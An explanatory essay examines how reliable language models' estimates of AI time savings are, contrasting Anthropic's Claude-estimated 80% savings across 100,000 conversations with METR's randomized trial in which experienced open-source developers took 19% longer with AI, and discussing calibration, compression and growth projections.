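# How reliable are language models' estimates of the time they save?

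## What a claim of time saved compares

Language models are computer programs, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions, write prose and code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer. Companies and researchers now ask them how long a task would have taken a person without AI, and so how much time the AI saved. These estimates inform forecasts of economic growth and reports on how much AI speeds up AI research, so their reliability matters well beyond the individual task.

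Two results from 2025 seem to conflict. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations between users and Claude, and Claude estimated that AI had cut the time for the tasks in them by about 80%. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomized trial at the evaluation organization METR, and software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

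The two figures come from different tasks, tools and methods. Anthropic's users asked a chatbot for help with work ranging from legal questions to lesson plans. METR's developers worked on large, mature software projects they had known for years, mostly with an AI code editor and the Claude models of early 2025. Claude inferred durations from transcripts, while the developers recorded their own working time. Both figures could be right for the work they cover, though either could be wrong.

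### The time that nobody observed

Every claim of time saved compares how long a task took with AI to how long it would have taken without it, which no one observed. Suppose an analyst writes a report in an hour with AI. She can't find out how long it would have taken her without AI by writing it again, because she now knows what the report says.

*Time without AI* is how long a person would need for the task unaided. Researchers have to estimate it or measure it in a control group, on similar tasks where people may not use AI. *Time with AI* is how long the person works on the same task with AI help to get a usable result. It includes checking and repairing the output, but not minutes when the model runs while the person does something else. In the Anthropic study, this time was also an estimate, which Claude made from each transcript. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not account for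 further work outside the conversation.

Two quantities follow:

- *time saved* = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)
- *speedup factor* = time without AI ÷ time with AI

They carry the same information, and 1 ÷ (1 − time saved) turns a saving into a factor.

| Time saved | Speedup factor | A task of 60 minutes now takes |
|---|---|---|
| −19% (19% longer) | 0.84 | 71 minutes |
| 0% | 1 | 60 minutes |
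| 50% | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 5 | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 10 | 6 minutes |
| 95% | 20 | 3 minutes |

Percentages can obscure differences between large savings. Going from 80% to 90% doubles the speedup factor, from 5 to 10. Expressed as factors, the two 2025 results are 5 and 0.84, roughly a sixfold difference. Factors also make the effect of errors easy to calculate. If a model estimates the time without AI at twice its true length, a reported factor of 5 is really 2.5, and a reported saving of 80% is really 60%. The estimates would have to be five times too long for the whole saving to disappear.

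Everyday language can blur the difference between time taken and pace. Becker and colleagues call their result a "slowdown" of 19%, but note that this is a mild abuse of language, because slowing down properly refers to a rate. If tasks take 19% longer, the pace is about 16% lower.

The time saved also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose AI cuts a ten-minute task to one minute but stretches a ten-hour task to eleven hours. The mean of the two percentages is a saving of 40%, but the person works 8% longer in total. Becker and colleagues define their effect as a ratio of average times, while Anthropic based its calculation on the median estimate for each kind of task. These methods could produce different results even with perfect data.

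### Three questions about a task

A user can ask a model how long a task would take a person, how long the model itself will take, or whether the model will succeed. A model that answers one of these questions well may not answer the others well.

Models have estimated their own running time poorly. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found forecasts four to seven times too long, with models predicting minutes for work that took them seconds. Models may sometimes give the time a human would need instead of their own, but at least some newer models distinguish the two. In a preliminary test in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), two models estimated three to four times longer for a skilled professional than for themselves. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about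 its chances of success, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they were more likely to complete.

A claim of time saved needs an estimate of how long a task would take a person without AI and some measure of how long that person spends on it with AI. The model's running time doesn't measure the person's time. A model may write a program in ten minutes that somebody then spends two hours reviewing, or it may work for three hours while its user is asleep. If a person tries AI, gives up and does the job by hand, the time spent on both attempts counts.

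### Right order, wrong size

A model can be excellent at telling long tasks from short ones and still give a badly wrong figure for time saved. Here are five invented tasks, with times in minutes:

| Task | True time without AI | Doubled estimate | Compressed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a web page | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Answer a complaint | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Summarize a report | 45 | 90 | 42 |
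| Find a software bug | 90 | 180 | 60 |
| Write a small program | 240 | 480 | 98 |

The doubled estimates put the tasks in exactly the right order. But if people take just as long with AI as without it, the estimates show a 50% saving on every task, even though the AI saves nothing.

Calibration is agreement between the size of estimates and what happens, and the doubled column lacks it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration* that an algorithm can rank patients well by risk while overestimating the risk for all of them. Of the patients whom an algorithm puts at a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should turn out to have the disease. The same check applies to durations, so tasks that a model puts at one hour should take about an hour on average.

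Studies of time estimates mostly report correlations. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's ρ) ranks the tasks by estimated time and by actual time, then compares the two rankings. It is 1 when they match, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. *Log correlation* also uses the sizes of the times, measuring how closely the logarithms of the estimated and actual times follow a straight line. Durations run from minutes to weeks, so without logarithms a few very long tasks would dominate the result. On the log scale, an error of a factor of two counts the same for a ten-minute task as for a ten-hour one.

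Both measures give the doubled estimates a perfect 1. Doubling adds the same amount to every logarithm, and adding a constant to every value doesn't change a correlation. Bland and Altman (2003) showed this with simulated measurements in *Applying the Right Statistics*. They added two units to every reading of one instrument, and its correlation with the other stayed at 0.86. Something similar happens with real time estimates. In an analysis of coding transcripts, METR (2026) used a *model judge*, a language model that reads a record of work and gives a rating or an estimate. The judge's estimates of time without AI had a log correlation of 0.83 with people's own estimates, but were longer in most cases.

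The last column of the table shows a different fault, *compression*. The estimates vary too little, so the short tasks come out too long and the long ones too short. The longest task really takes 24 times as long as the shortest, and the estimates make it about five times. Rank correlation is again 1, and so, apart from rounding, is log correlation, because the points still lie on a straight line. The line is only too flat. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore fit the line itself:

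log(estimate) = α + β · log(actual time) + error

They call the slope β the compression exponent. It is 1 when estimates grow in proportion to the actual times, as in the doubled column, where the excess shows up in α. In the compressed column, β is 0.5. Anthropic saw compression when it tested Claude on software tasks with known durations. If the times with AI are right, compression makes AI look more helpful than it is on short tasks and less helpful than it is on long ones.

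But a slope below 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because random error in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens the line. Bland and Altman simulated two unbiased measurements of the same quantity and still got a slope of 0.84. This effect, called regression towards the mean, is likely with task durations. A job that took all day often did so because something broke that nobody could have foreseen from its description, so even a sensible estimate will look too short. Grouping tasks by estimated instead of actual time, as in the one-hour check above, helps because bad luck in the actual times then averages out within each group.

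### What a randomized trial identifies

A randomized trial chooses at random which tasks or people may use AI, so that those without AI can be used to estimate what would have happened to the others without it. This does not recover the missing time for any one task. In the METR trial, each developer listed real tasks from their own project, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Because the developers fixed the list before the assignment, AI could not change what counted as a task.

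Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike on average, but in a single trial one group can still end up with harder tasks, especially when there are few of them. Before the tasks were assigned, the developers forecast how long each would take without AI, and Becker and colleagues used these forecasts to correct for differences in difficulty.

The 19% increase in time is an average for those tasks and those developers. Every task could have taken about a fifth longer, or AI could have halved the time for some tasks and doubled it for others. The figure is also the effect of *allowing* AI, since the developers could choose not to use it where they expected no help, whereas every conversation in Anthropic's sample involved somebody using Claude.

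According to *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), the average effect estimated in a trial applies only to that trial's sample, which is often chosen for convenience, and applying it to another group or even to one individual from the trial requires justification. Becker and colleagues make a similar point about their own result, which they consider consistent with large time savings in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

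Trials can also have *selection effects*, which are distortions that arise when the tasks or people studied differ from those the claim is about. A developer who expects a lot from AI may not want to risk having to work without it. METR (2026) reported that selection had increased in its second study and attributed this mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI. Randomization doesn't correct for this because the selection happens before random assignment.

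A model judge is attractive because it can estimate the time saved on a single task, or on a hundred thousand tasks in occupations where nobody has run a trial. But its estimates involve no control group, and averaging over more conversations does not remove an error that all the estimates share.

### Speed and value

Even a perfectly measured speedup factor doesn't establish the *value gain*, which is how much more useful work a person delivers. The two differ once people change what they do because AI has made some tasks quick.

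METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (sets of code changes offered for inclusion in a project). Each takes an hour, and without AI the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still splits the day evenly and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of a factor of 1.33. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken twelve hours instead of eight, a factor of 1.5. The gain in value lies between these two factors and depends on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. It is about 1.41 if value is the square root of the product of the two counts, which METR assumes for illustration.

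The gap widens quickly with larger speedups. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the same reasoning gives 1.67 for the old work, 2.24 for value and 3 for the new work.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that the three figures always fall in this order for a person who divides their time to get the most value and for whom doubling every activity doubles that value. Their extreme case of *task substitution* is the "Cadillac task", which a person would never have done without AI but now does because it takes almost no time. One of the two researchers had begun building personal apps once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt, which cut months of effort to minutes. But he had built essentially none before, which is a sign that they were not worth much to him.

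So even if a model judge perfectly estimates how long work would take without AI, the result can mislead anyone who treats it as a measure of productivity. Epoch AI, a research organization, had model judges estimate the unassisted effort behind code that 41 core contributors added to OpenAI's public Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, the judges estimated more than 24 hours of work for 8% of contributor-days, which no engineer could have done in a day without AI. Epoch AI interprets this to mean that engineers without AI would have built less, or built differently, so it treats the estimates as only an upper bound on time saved. For similar reasons, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to measure how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it.

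The ordering in the engineer example depends on people knowing where AI helps them. METR notes that people divide their time according to the speedup they perceive, and that misjudging that speedup could even reverse the order. The developers in METR's own trial believed afterwards that AI had made them faster.

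## Claude's estimates for 100,000 conversations

For its November 2025 study, Anthropic took 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service for free and paying users. To protect users' privacy, Claude processed the anonymized transcripts and the researchers worked with aggregated results. Claude estimated how long the work in each conversation would take without AI and how long it took with AI, using a separate prompt for each estimate.

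### What the prompts asked

In response to one prompt, Claude estimates how many hours "a competent professional would need" for the tasks that Claude did in the conversation, assuming the professional has the right skills, all the relevant context and the necessary tools. In response to another, Claude estimates how many minutes the user spent on the tasks with the model. This second prompt lists things to consider, such as the number and complexity of the user's messages, realistic typing and reading speeds, and time for thinking and reviewing the output. For each estimate, Claude writes a few sentences of reasoning and then gives a single number.

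The two prompts concern different people. A tenant who asks Claude about a lease usually isn't a lawyer, but the method compares the minutes the tenant spent to the hours a lawyer would need. The tenant working alone might have needed days or never tried. Anthropic points out that hiring a professional and explaining the situation takes resources that the estimates leave out, so the true gain could be larger. It could also be smaller if Claude's work is worse than a professional's.

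In the prompt for estimating time without AI, the task is whatever Claude did. If a user asks a short question and gets a four-page memo, then on a literal reading the estimate is the time a professional would need to write four pages, even if the user wanted one paragraph. The estimate doesn't depend on whether the memo was correct.

Claude had to infer how long the user spent on the task with AI from the transcript alone, because the prompt template includes no separate timing data. It could not see work that the user did before the first message or after the last. Claude was instructed to count time spent carrying out suggestions or running code elsewhere, if directly relevant, but a transcript often has little evidence of that time. Anthropic notes that such unseen work, including further sessions on the same task, would reduce the savings.

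The researchers then grouped the conversations by occupational task, using O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. They took the median estimate for each task and weighted these medians by the number of conversations to calculate overall averages. Using medians limited the influence of Claude's occasional extreme answers, such as estimates that some programming tasks would take a person years. The researchers then multiplied the hours by the average wage in the matching occupation to estimate the cost of having a professional do the task.

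"Occupational task" is an odd label for many of these conversations, and the study describes no step that removes those unrelated to work. Anthropic (2026) had Claude sort by purpose a newer sample from the same service for *Economic primitives*, the January 2026 report in its Economic Index series on how people use Claude. Only 46% of the conversations were for work, while 19% were for coursework and 35% were personal. Education was the second-largest category of tasks, consisting mostly of help with coursework and with developing teaching materials. A student's request for help with an essay can therefore count as a task from a teacher's job.

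### What Claude estimated

By Claude's estimates, the average task would take a professional about 1.4 hours without AI and cost $55 in wages. The estimated time savings were 81% for the median task and 84% for the median conversation, which Anthropic summarizes as about 80%. For most tasks, the estimated savings were between 50% and 95%, or a speedup of 2 to 20 times.

| Task or group of tasks | Estimated time saved | Speedup factor |
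|---|---|---|
| Checking diagnostic images | 20% | 1.25 |
| Hardware issues | 56% | 2.3 |
| Interpreting financial data | 80% | 5 |
| Writing invoices, memos and similar documents | 87% | 7.7 |
| Healthcare assistance | 90% | 10 |
| Compiling information from reports | about 95% | about 20 |
| Developing a curriculum | 96% | 25 |

Anthropic's explanation for the extremes is plausible. Experts can check a diagnostic image quickly without help, whereas Claude reads and extracts information from reports much faster than people do.

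The curriculum figure comes from tasks that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours and that users completed in 11 minutes. That is long enough to write a few messages and read the answers, but it leaves little time for a teacher to fit the material to a particular class. One more hour of such work would cut the speedup factor from 25 to below 4. Anthropic notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings than its own estimates, and suggests that unseen work of this kind may be one reason, along with the older models used in those trials.

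Estimated task length also varied by occupation. Without AI, management tasks averaged 2.0 hours and legal tasks averaged 1.8 hours, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 hours for food preparation, maintenance and transportation tasks. Occupations with higher wages tended to have longer tasks.

Claude's estimates of time with AI may vary much less than its estimates of time without AI. In the January 2026 sample, Anthropic compared requests for software development with requests for help managing personal life. Claude estimated that the software requests would take 3.3 hours without AI and the personal ones 1.8 hours, but that both would take about 15 minutes with AI. The difference in speedup between the two groups therefore comes almost entirely from the estimates of time without AI.

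This matters for one of the January report's main findings, that AI speeds up complex work more than simple work. On Claude.ai, the average speedup factor rose from 9 for requests that take a high school education to understand to 12 for those that take a college degree. The pattern could be real, but users should also need longer to read and check more difficult output. If Claude's estimates of their time hardly increase to reflect this, the speedup will seem to grow with difficulty even if it doesn't.

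The January averages are also higher than the November study's, with an estimated 3.1 hours without AI compared with 1.4. The November figure was an average of medians, which limits the effect of extreme estimates. A plain average over conversations would not, which may explain much of the difference.

### The test on software tickets

Anthropic checked the estimates in two ways. The researchers first reworded the prompt, for example by asking about an "employee with appropriate skills" instead of a "skilled professional". They ran each version on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The correlations between versions, on a log scale, ranged from 0.89 to 0.93.

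These figures show that the estimates are stable, but they don't measure accuracy. Claude read the same transcripts each time, so whatever skewed its estimates under one wording probably skewed them under the others. Correlations are also unaffected by a constant factor, so one wording could have produced consistently longer estimates than another.

To compare Claude's estimates with real durations, the researchers used tickets from open-source projects on Jira, a program in which software teams track bugs to fix and features to build. Each ticket recorded a developer's estimate and the time the work eventually took. The table below shows the results for 1,000 tickets. Its last column is the square of the log correlation, which is the share of the variation in log times that a straight-line fit accounts for.

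| Who estimated | Rank correlation | Log correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 | 23% |

Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates give directional information only slightly worse than the developers' own. That is fair for how well the estimates rank the tickets. When the size of the differences between tickets also counts, the developers' estimates account for about twice as much of the variation as Claude's.

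The developers had the large advantage of knowing the code and having seen how long similar work took, while Claude got only a title and a description. Claude also had to answer with only a number, whereas in the main study it read a whole conversation and reasoned before answering. Anthropic later reported that reasoning first substantially improved the time estimates, though it gave no figures. So the ticket test may understate how well Claude can estimate, from a coding conversation, how long the work would take without AI. The test also doesn't measure how well Claude estimates times for legal or teaching work, and computer and mathematical tasks made up only about a third of Claude.ai use in late 2025.

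Claude's estimates were much more compressed than the developers'. Even sensible estimates show some compression when a description leaves out much of what determines how long the work takes. If estimates are right on average on the log scale, at every estimated length, the compression exponent β equals the square of the log correlation. β would then be about 0.45 for the developers and 0.21 for Claude. Claude's stronger compression is therefore only weak evidence that its estimates are poorly calibrated.

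Claude also overestimated task times more often than it underestimated them. This is a more serious fault in a study of time saved, because it makes AI look more helpful overall. Anthropic infers that the real tasks may be slightly shorter than reported, but doesn't say how much Claude's estimates exceeded the tracked times on average.

When Claude was given ten example tickets with their true durations, log correlation rose by 0.02, which could easily be chance in a sample of 1,000, and rank correlation fell by 0.05. Ten examples can show roughly how long tickets in these projects take, but they are little help in telling which of two new tickets is harder. The most likely benefit is that Claude stops overestimating overall, which neither correlation measures.

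The main limitation of the ticket test is that it covers only one of the two estimates used to calculate time saved. Claude estimated how long developers took to complete their tickets, and the study uses this as a test of its estimates of time without AI. No user worked with Claude on these tickets, so the test couldn't check the estimates of time with AI or of time saved. The rewording check also covered only time without AI. An error in the time with AI matters just as much. If users spent 30 minutes where Claude estimated 15, the actual speedup factor is half the estimated one.

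In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had Claude estimate both durations, "which we validated in previous work". That work had checked Claude's estimates against real durations for only one of the two. Anthropic was more accurate in the November study, where it acknowledged that it lacked real-world data to validate Claude's estimates.

### From time saved to economic growth

Anthropic went on to ask what the estimates would imply for the whole US economy. It used Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics for adding up efficiency gains. In a competitive economy without distortions, a gain in one activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's weight in the economy, at least as a first approximation. The calculation has four steps:

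1. For each occupation, Claude estimates how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each task that O*NET lists. The researchers convert the hours into shares of working time. Programmers, for example, spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code.
2. Each task gets a gain equal to the natural logarithm of its speedup factor. A factor of 5 gives 1.61. Tasks that do not appear in the sample get zero.
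3. The researchers multiply each gain by the task's share of working time and by the occupation's share of all US wages.
4. They add up the results and spread the total over ten years.

In one line:

gain in labor productivity = Σ (share of US wages × share of working time × ln(speedup factor))

The calculation implies that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth, doubling the 1.8% annual rate since 2019. After a decade, output per worker would be about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been. If AI made people five times as fast wherever they used it, a total gain of this size would correspond to using it for about 11% of all US working time, weighted by wages.

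Anthropic also gives the result as growth in *total factor productivity*, which measures output against labor and capital together. Multiplying 1.8% by labor's share of income, about 0.6, yields 1.1% a year. Actual growth averaged 0.7% a year from 2015 to 2024. Software developers account for 19% of the gain, and general and operations managers come next with about 6%. Restaurants, construction and retail contribute little, mostly because few of their tasks appeared in the conversations.

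The wage shares come from official statistics. Claude estimated the other quantities in the formula, including how each occupation's working week is divided. Because the formula uses logarithms, its result is fairly insensitive to errors in the speedup factors. Halving them all, from 5 to 2.5, would still give about 1.0% a year.

The calculation's economic assumptions are harder to defend as forecasts. It assumes that the whole US economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models stay as they were in 2025. Anthropic presents the figure as an exercise, not a prediction. It expects the models to improve, so it thinks the figure could be roughly a lower bound, although uneven adoption might reduce the gains in the short term.

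The formula also applies Claude's estimates to every instance of a task, but Anthropic acknowledges that users probably bring Claude the instances where they expect it to be most useful. A manager might use Claude to draft routine memos but write delicate ones without it. The formula would then apply the estimated savings on the routine memos to the delicate ones too.

Hulten's theorem is also only a first approximation. It works best for small changes, and a fivefold speedup is large. Once some tasks take a fifth of the time, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up fill most of the day. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who writes reports faster but still has to drive to every house.

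### Failed tasks and bottlenecks

The November calculation counted the full gain from each task, whether or not Claude had done it properly. In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation on a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from its API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Both samples again implied growth of 1.8 percentage points a year. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of the Claude.ai conversations and 49% of the API records. When the researchers allowed for failure by multiplying each task's gain by its success rate, the implied growth fell to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API.

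This correction counts a failed attempt as saving no time, but a failed attempt also wastes some of the user's time. If the estimated savings are right, the difference is minor. If each failure wasted a fifth of the time the task would take without AI, the Claude.ai figure would fall from 1.2 to about 1.1. The time spent checking answers could be much larger. Users don't know which third of the answers will be bad, so they have to check the good ones too, and multiplying by a success rate doesn't account for that time.

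The success rates are based on Claude's judgments of its own work. Anthropic compared such judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and describes its measures as directionally accurate but not exact. If Claude counts faulty work as successful, the correction is too small.

The January report also dealt with the home inspector's problem. Its model includes a number, σ, for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another within an occupation. A value of 1 reproduces the original calculation. Below 1, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up become bottlenecks. Teachers who plan lessons faster, for instance, still have to spend the same hours in the classroom. Above 1, workers can shift towards the tasks where AI helps most. The results cover a wide range:

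| Version of the calculation | Added growth, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| As in November 2025 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 (Claude.ai), 1.0 (API) |
| With bottlenecks (σ = 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| With bottlenecks and failed tasks | 0.8 (Claude.ai), 0.6 (API) |
| With easy substitution (σ = 1.5) | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Counting rare tasks as well (Claude.ai) | about 5 |

The last row, which Anthropic mentions only in a footnote, shows how much the result depends on which tasks are counted. A million conversations contain many more kinds of task than 100,000 do, and the formula adds a gain for every task counted. Counting all tasks with at least 15 conversations would have raised the result to about 5 points a year. Anthropic counted only those with at least 200, or 0.02% of the sample. It says it chose this threshold because it reproduced the earlier result, so the two reports'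 agreement on 1.8 is not independent confirmation. The threshold is not arbitrary, though, since privacy rules had already imposed a similar limit of 0.015% on the smaller sample.

The right threshold is unclear. A task that appears in 15 of a million conversations may be one where Claude would help many people who haven't tried it yet, or it may be a few odd requests that happen to fit the description of somebody's job.

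### The later 2026 reports

Later editions of the Economic Index have continued to use the time estimates but have done little to test them. *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), reported that the estimated time tasks would take without AI had fallen by about two minutes on Claude.ai since the previous report, and it still relied on Claude to judge success.

The main text of the June 2026 edition gives no new estimate of time saved or revised growth figure, and it does not compare Claude's time estimates with tracked times. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, and 86% said that AI had made their work faster. These are users' impressions, and the survey excluded people who rarely use Claude.

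The June edition also describes a change in how people work that will make it harder to estimate how long tasks take with AI. People now use Claude much of the time for long tasks that it does on its own, and Anthropic says chat transcripts no longer fully capture what people do with it. When users write a blog post or an article in the chat products, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude work more independently, the median session for the same kind of output has only one human message, which gives almost no indication of whether the user then spent five minutes or two hours on the draft.

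Anthropic has better evidence than Claude's guesses for how long users work within a conversation. The June edition uses usage records to compare the active time that men and women spend in chat. Comparing such records with Claude's estimates for the same conversations would be the first real test of its estimates of time spent with AI, though it would still miss whatever users do after they close the window.

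## METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers were slower with AI

In METR's trial, people recorded how long they worked with AI, whereas in Anthropic's study Claude had to infer this time from transcripts. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had five years of experience with their project and had made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. The projects were on average about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and their maintainers expected high-quality contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

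### How the trial worked

Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to build and other tasks, splitting larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for it. Together, the developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

METR gave the developers Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and an AI agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. METR also trained them to use the agent on their own projects. They could choose any AI tool but mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

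Developers reported how many minutes they actively worked on each task, first until they submitted the code for review and then on any changes the reviewer requested. They didn't count time spent waiting for a reviewer. This is close to an ideal measure of time with AI, because it covers the work needed to make the code good enough to use. For the 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study, the researchers used the average time spent on requested changes in the same group.

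The developers reported their own times, which might be wrong, but most also recorded their screens. On the tasks with recordings, work took 24% longer with AI according to the reported times and 25% longer according to the length of the recordings.

The researchers then fitted this equation, in which AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise:

log(time) = a + b · AI + c · log(forecast of time without AI) + error

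The effect of AI is e^b − 1. The forecast term corrects for difficulty, because random assignment happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Average times were 34% longer with AI, and the adjusted estimate is 19%. The correction doesn't require accurate forecasts. If developers had forecast half the true time for every task, only the constant a would change.

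### What people believed and what happened

The 95% confidence interval around the 19% increase runs from 2% to 39%. Hardly anyone had expected a slowdown:

| Who | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

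The 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts had read a detailed description of the trial, and METR paid them more for more accurate forecasts. The description listed 25% of the developers as having used Cursor before, when 44% had. If anything, this error should have made the experts more cautious.

The developers' later estimate is more surprising than their forecasts, because by then they had done the work. It is also cruder, since each developer made a pair of forecasts for every task but gave a single figure in the exit survey for the effect of AI on all their tasks.

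Even at the favorable end of the confidence interval, AI made tasks take 2% longer, while the developers believed it had saved them time. METR (2025) later said it had stronger evidence for this gap between belief and measurement than for the slowdown, and thought the gap was more likely to hold in other settings. Its staff considered putting the gap in the headline instead of the slowdown, but decided against it partly because they might be overrating AI themselves, in which case playing down the slowdown would have misled people.

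The developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but their forecasts put the tasks in roughly the right order. Their forecasts of time without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times of tasks done without it, and the corresponding correlation for tasks done with AI was 0.64. They also had some sense of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast savings of at least a third, and the slowdown was larger where they had forecast smaller savings.

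The averages suggest that the developers' forecasts were nearly right for tasks done without AI but about a third too low for tasks done with it. Becker and colleagues report a mean of 2.0 hours over all tasks, and an unadjusted difference of 34%, with tasks done with AI taking longer. Together these figures imply that tasks took about 100 minutes without AI and about 135 minutes with it. The developers' average forecasts were 106 and 87 minutes, respectively.

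This trial tested people's judgment, not a language model's estimates of time, so it can't show that Claude's estimate of an 80% saving is wrong. But it is a good reason not to treat users' impressions, such as those in Anthropic's survey, as confirmation of such an estimate.

### Why AI may have cost time

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using interviews, surveys, comparisons between groups of tasks, and recordings labeled in steps of about ten seconds. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for ten. They call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to compare many subgroups reliably.

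One of the five factors is overoptimism about AI. Developers could always decline to use AI, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Overoptimism explains why they kept using it, but not why it slowed them down.

The other four concern the projects and the tools. One is that the developers knew the code so well that AI had little to add. For the later half of the tasks, METR had developers rate their experience with each type of task before starting, and the slowdown was larger where they rated themselves highly. It was also larger where they needed little reference material. By contrast, a developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) thought a task involving them would have taken three hours more without AI.

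The projects were also large and complex, and several developers said that AI made stray edits elsewhere in the code, which they had to find and remove. Much of what the developers knew about their projects was not written down. One developer compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where a change belongs. The evidence for these two explanations comes mainly from what developers said, since the trial had no small or new projects for comparison.

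Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters of them read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. In the labeled recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the code and writing it by hand.

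To test reliability more directly, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects (*Research Update*, 2025). Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then examined 15 of its attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Even the four that passed the maintainers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting.

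This helps explain why a model that did well on benchmarks was less useful in these projects, but it doesn't fully explain a slowdown. The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt usable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks themselves. These figures suggest that repairing an attempt would have been quicker than starting from scratch, but the estimates are rough and leave out the time that developers in the trial spent writing prompts, waiting and trying again.

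For the ten explanations that remained unclear, the evidence was mixed or thin:

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The study led developers to overuse AI | Several said this sometimes happened, but the comparison with normal users showed no clear effect |
| The tasks were unusual | Developers called them standard but smaller than usual |
| AI led developers to do more on each task | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, which could be chance (p = 0.16) |
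| Developers chose the order of their tasks | None reported saving one kind of task for their better hours |
| Heavy AI users stayed away | Nobody raised this during recruitment |
| AI made work easier instead of faster | Reports differed, but 69% kept using Cursor afterwards |
| AI led to worse first versions | Changes after review took 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, not a significant difference |
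| Developers used the tools poorly | The slowdown was similar for those with and without earlier Cursor experience |
| Waiting for AI output cost time | It took about 4% of working time |
| Other ways of running the models would have worked better | The trial didn't test this, though earlier studies with similar use had found savings |

The third row matters most for interpreting the result, because if developers used AI to do more thorough work, some of the extra time was useful. But AI may just write longer code for the same function. Also, the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the rest, when this explanation would have them slowed down more.

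Waiting may waste more time than the 4% suggests if people get distracted while a model works. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant wrote that many of his gains from AI had gone to looking at Facebook or X while a prompt ran, and staying there much longer than the prompt took, but that this was much less true during the study, where he was more conscientious. The recordings fit with his account: they would have included such breaks unless he paused them, and they implied almost the same slowdown as the reported minutes. Distraction probably explains little of the 19% slowdown, though it may well be a larger problem in ordinary work, where nobody is recording the screen.

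Becker and colleagues consider six explanations for the slowdown unlikely, most of them possible flaws in the trial. Developers who used comparable editors for both kinds of task still took 24% longer with AI, so an unfamiliar editor is an unlikely cause. Developers also rarely used AI when it was forbidden. The researchers found three uses in 54 recordings of such tasks. Where AI was allowed, developers went without it in only about 16% of the labeled recordings. Developers who completed all their assigned tasks were still 21% slower with AI, so unfinished tasks are an unlikely cause too.

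Other statistical methods gave similar results, as did extreme assumptions about the missing review times. Adding an hour to the unreviewed tasks in one group but not the other moved the estimated slowdown only to 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the hour. The developers mostly used models that were among the best available at the time.

### Familiar code, early tools, few developers

Even if the measurement is accurate, it may not apply elsewhere. Becker and colleagues don't claim that most software developers are slower with AI, and they list the developers' familiarity with the code among the likely causes of the slowdown. The result is even weaker evidence about people with no expertise in the task, such as a tenant with a question about a lease.

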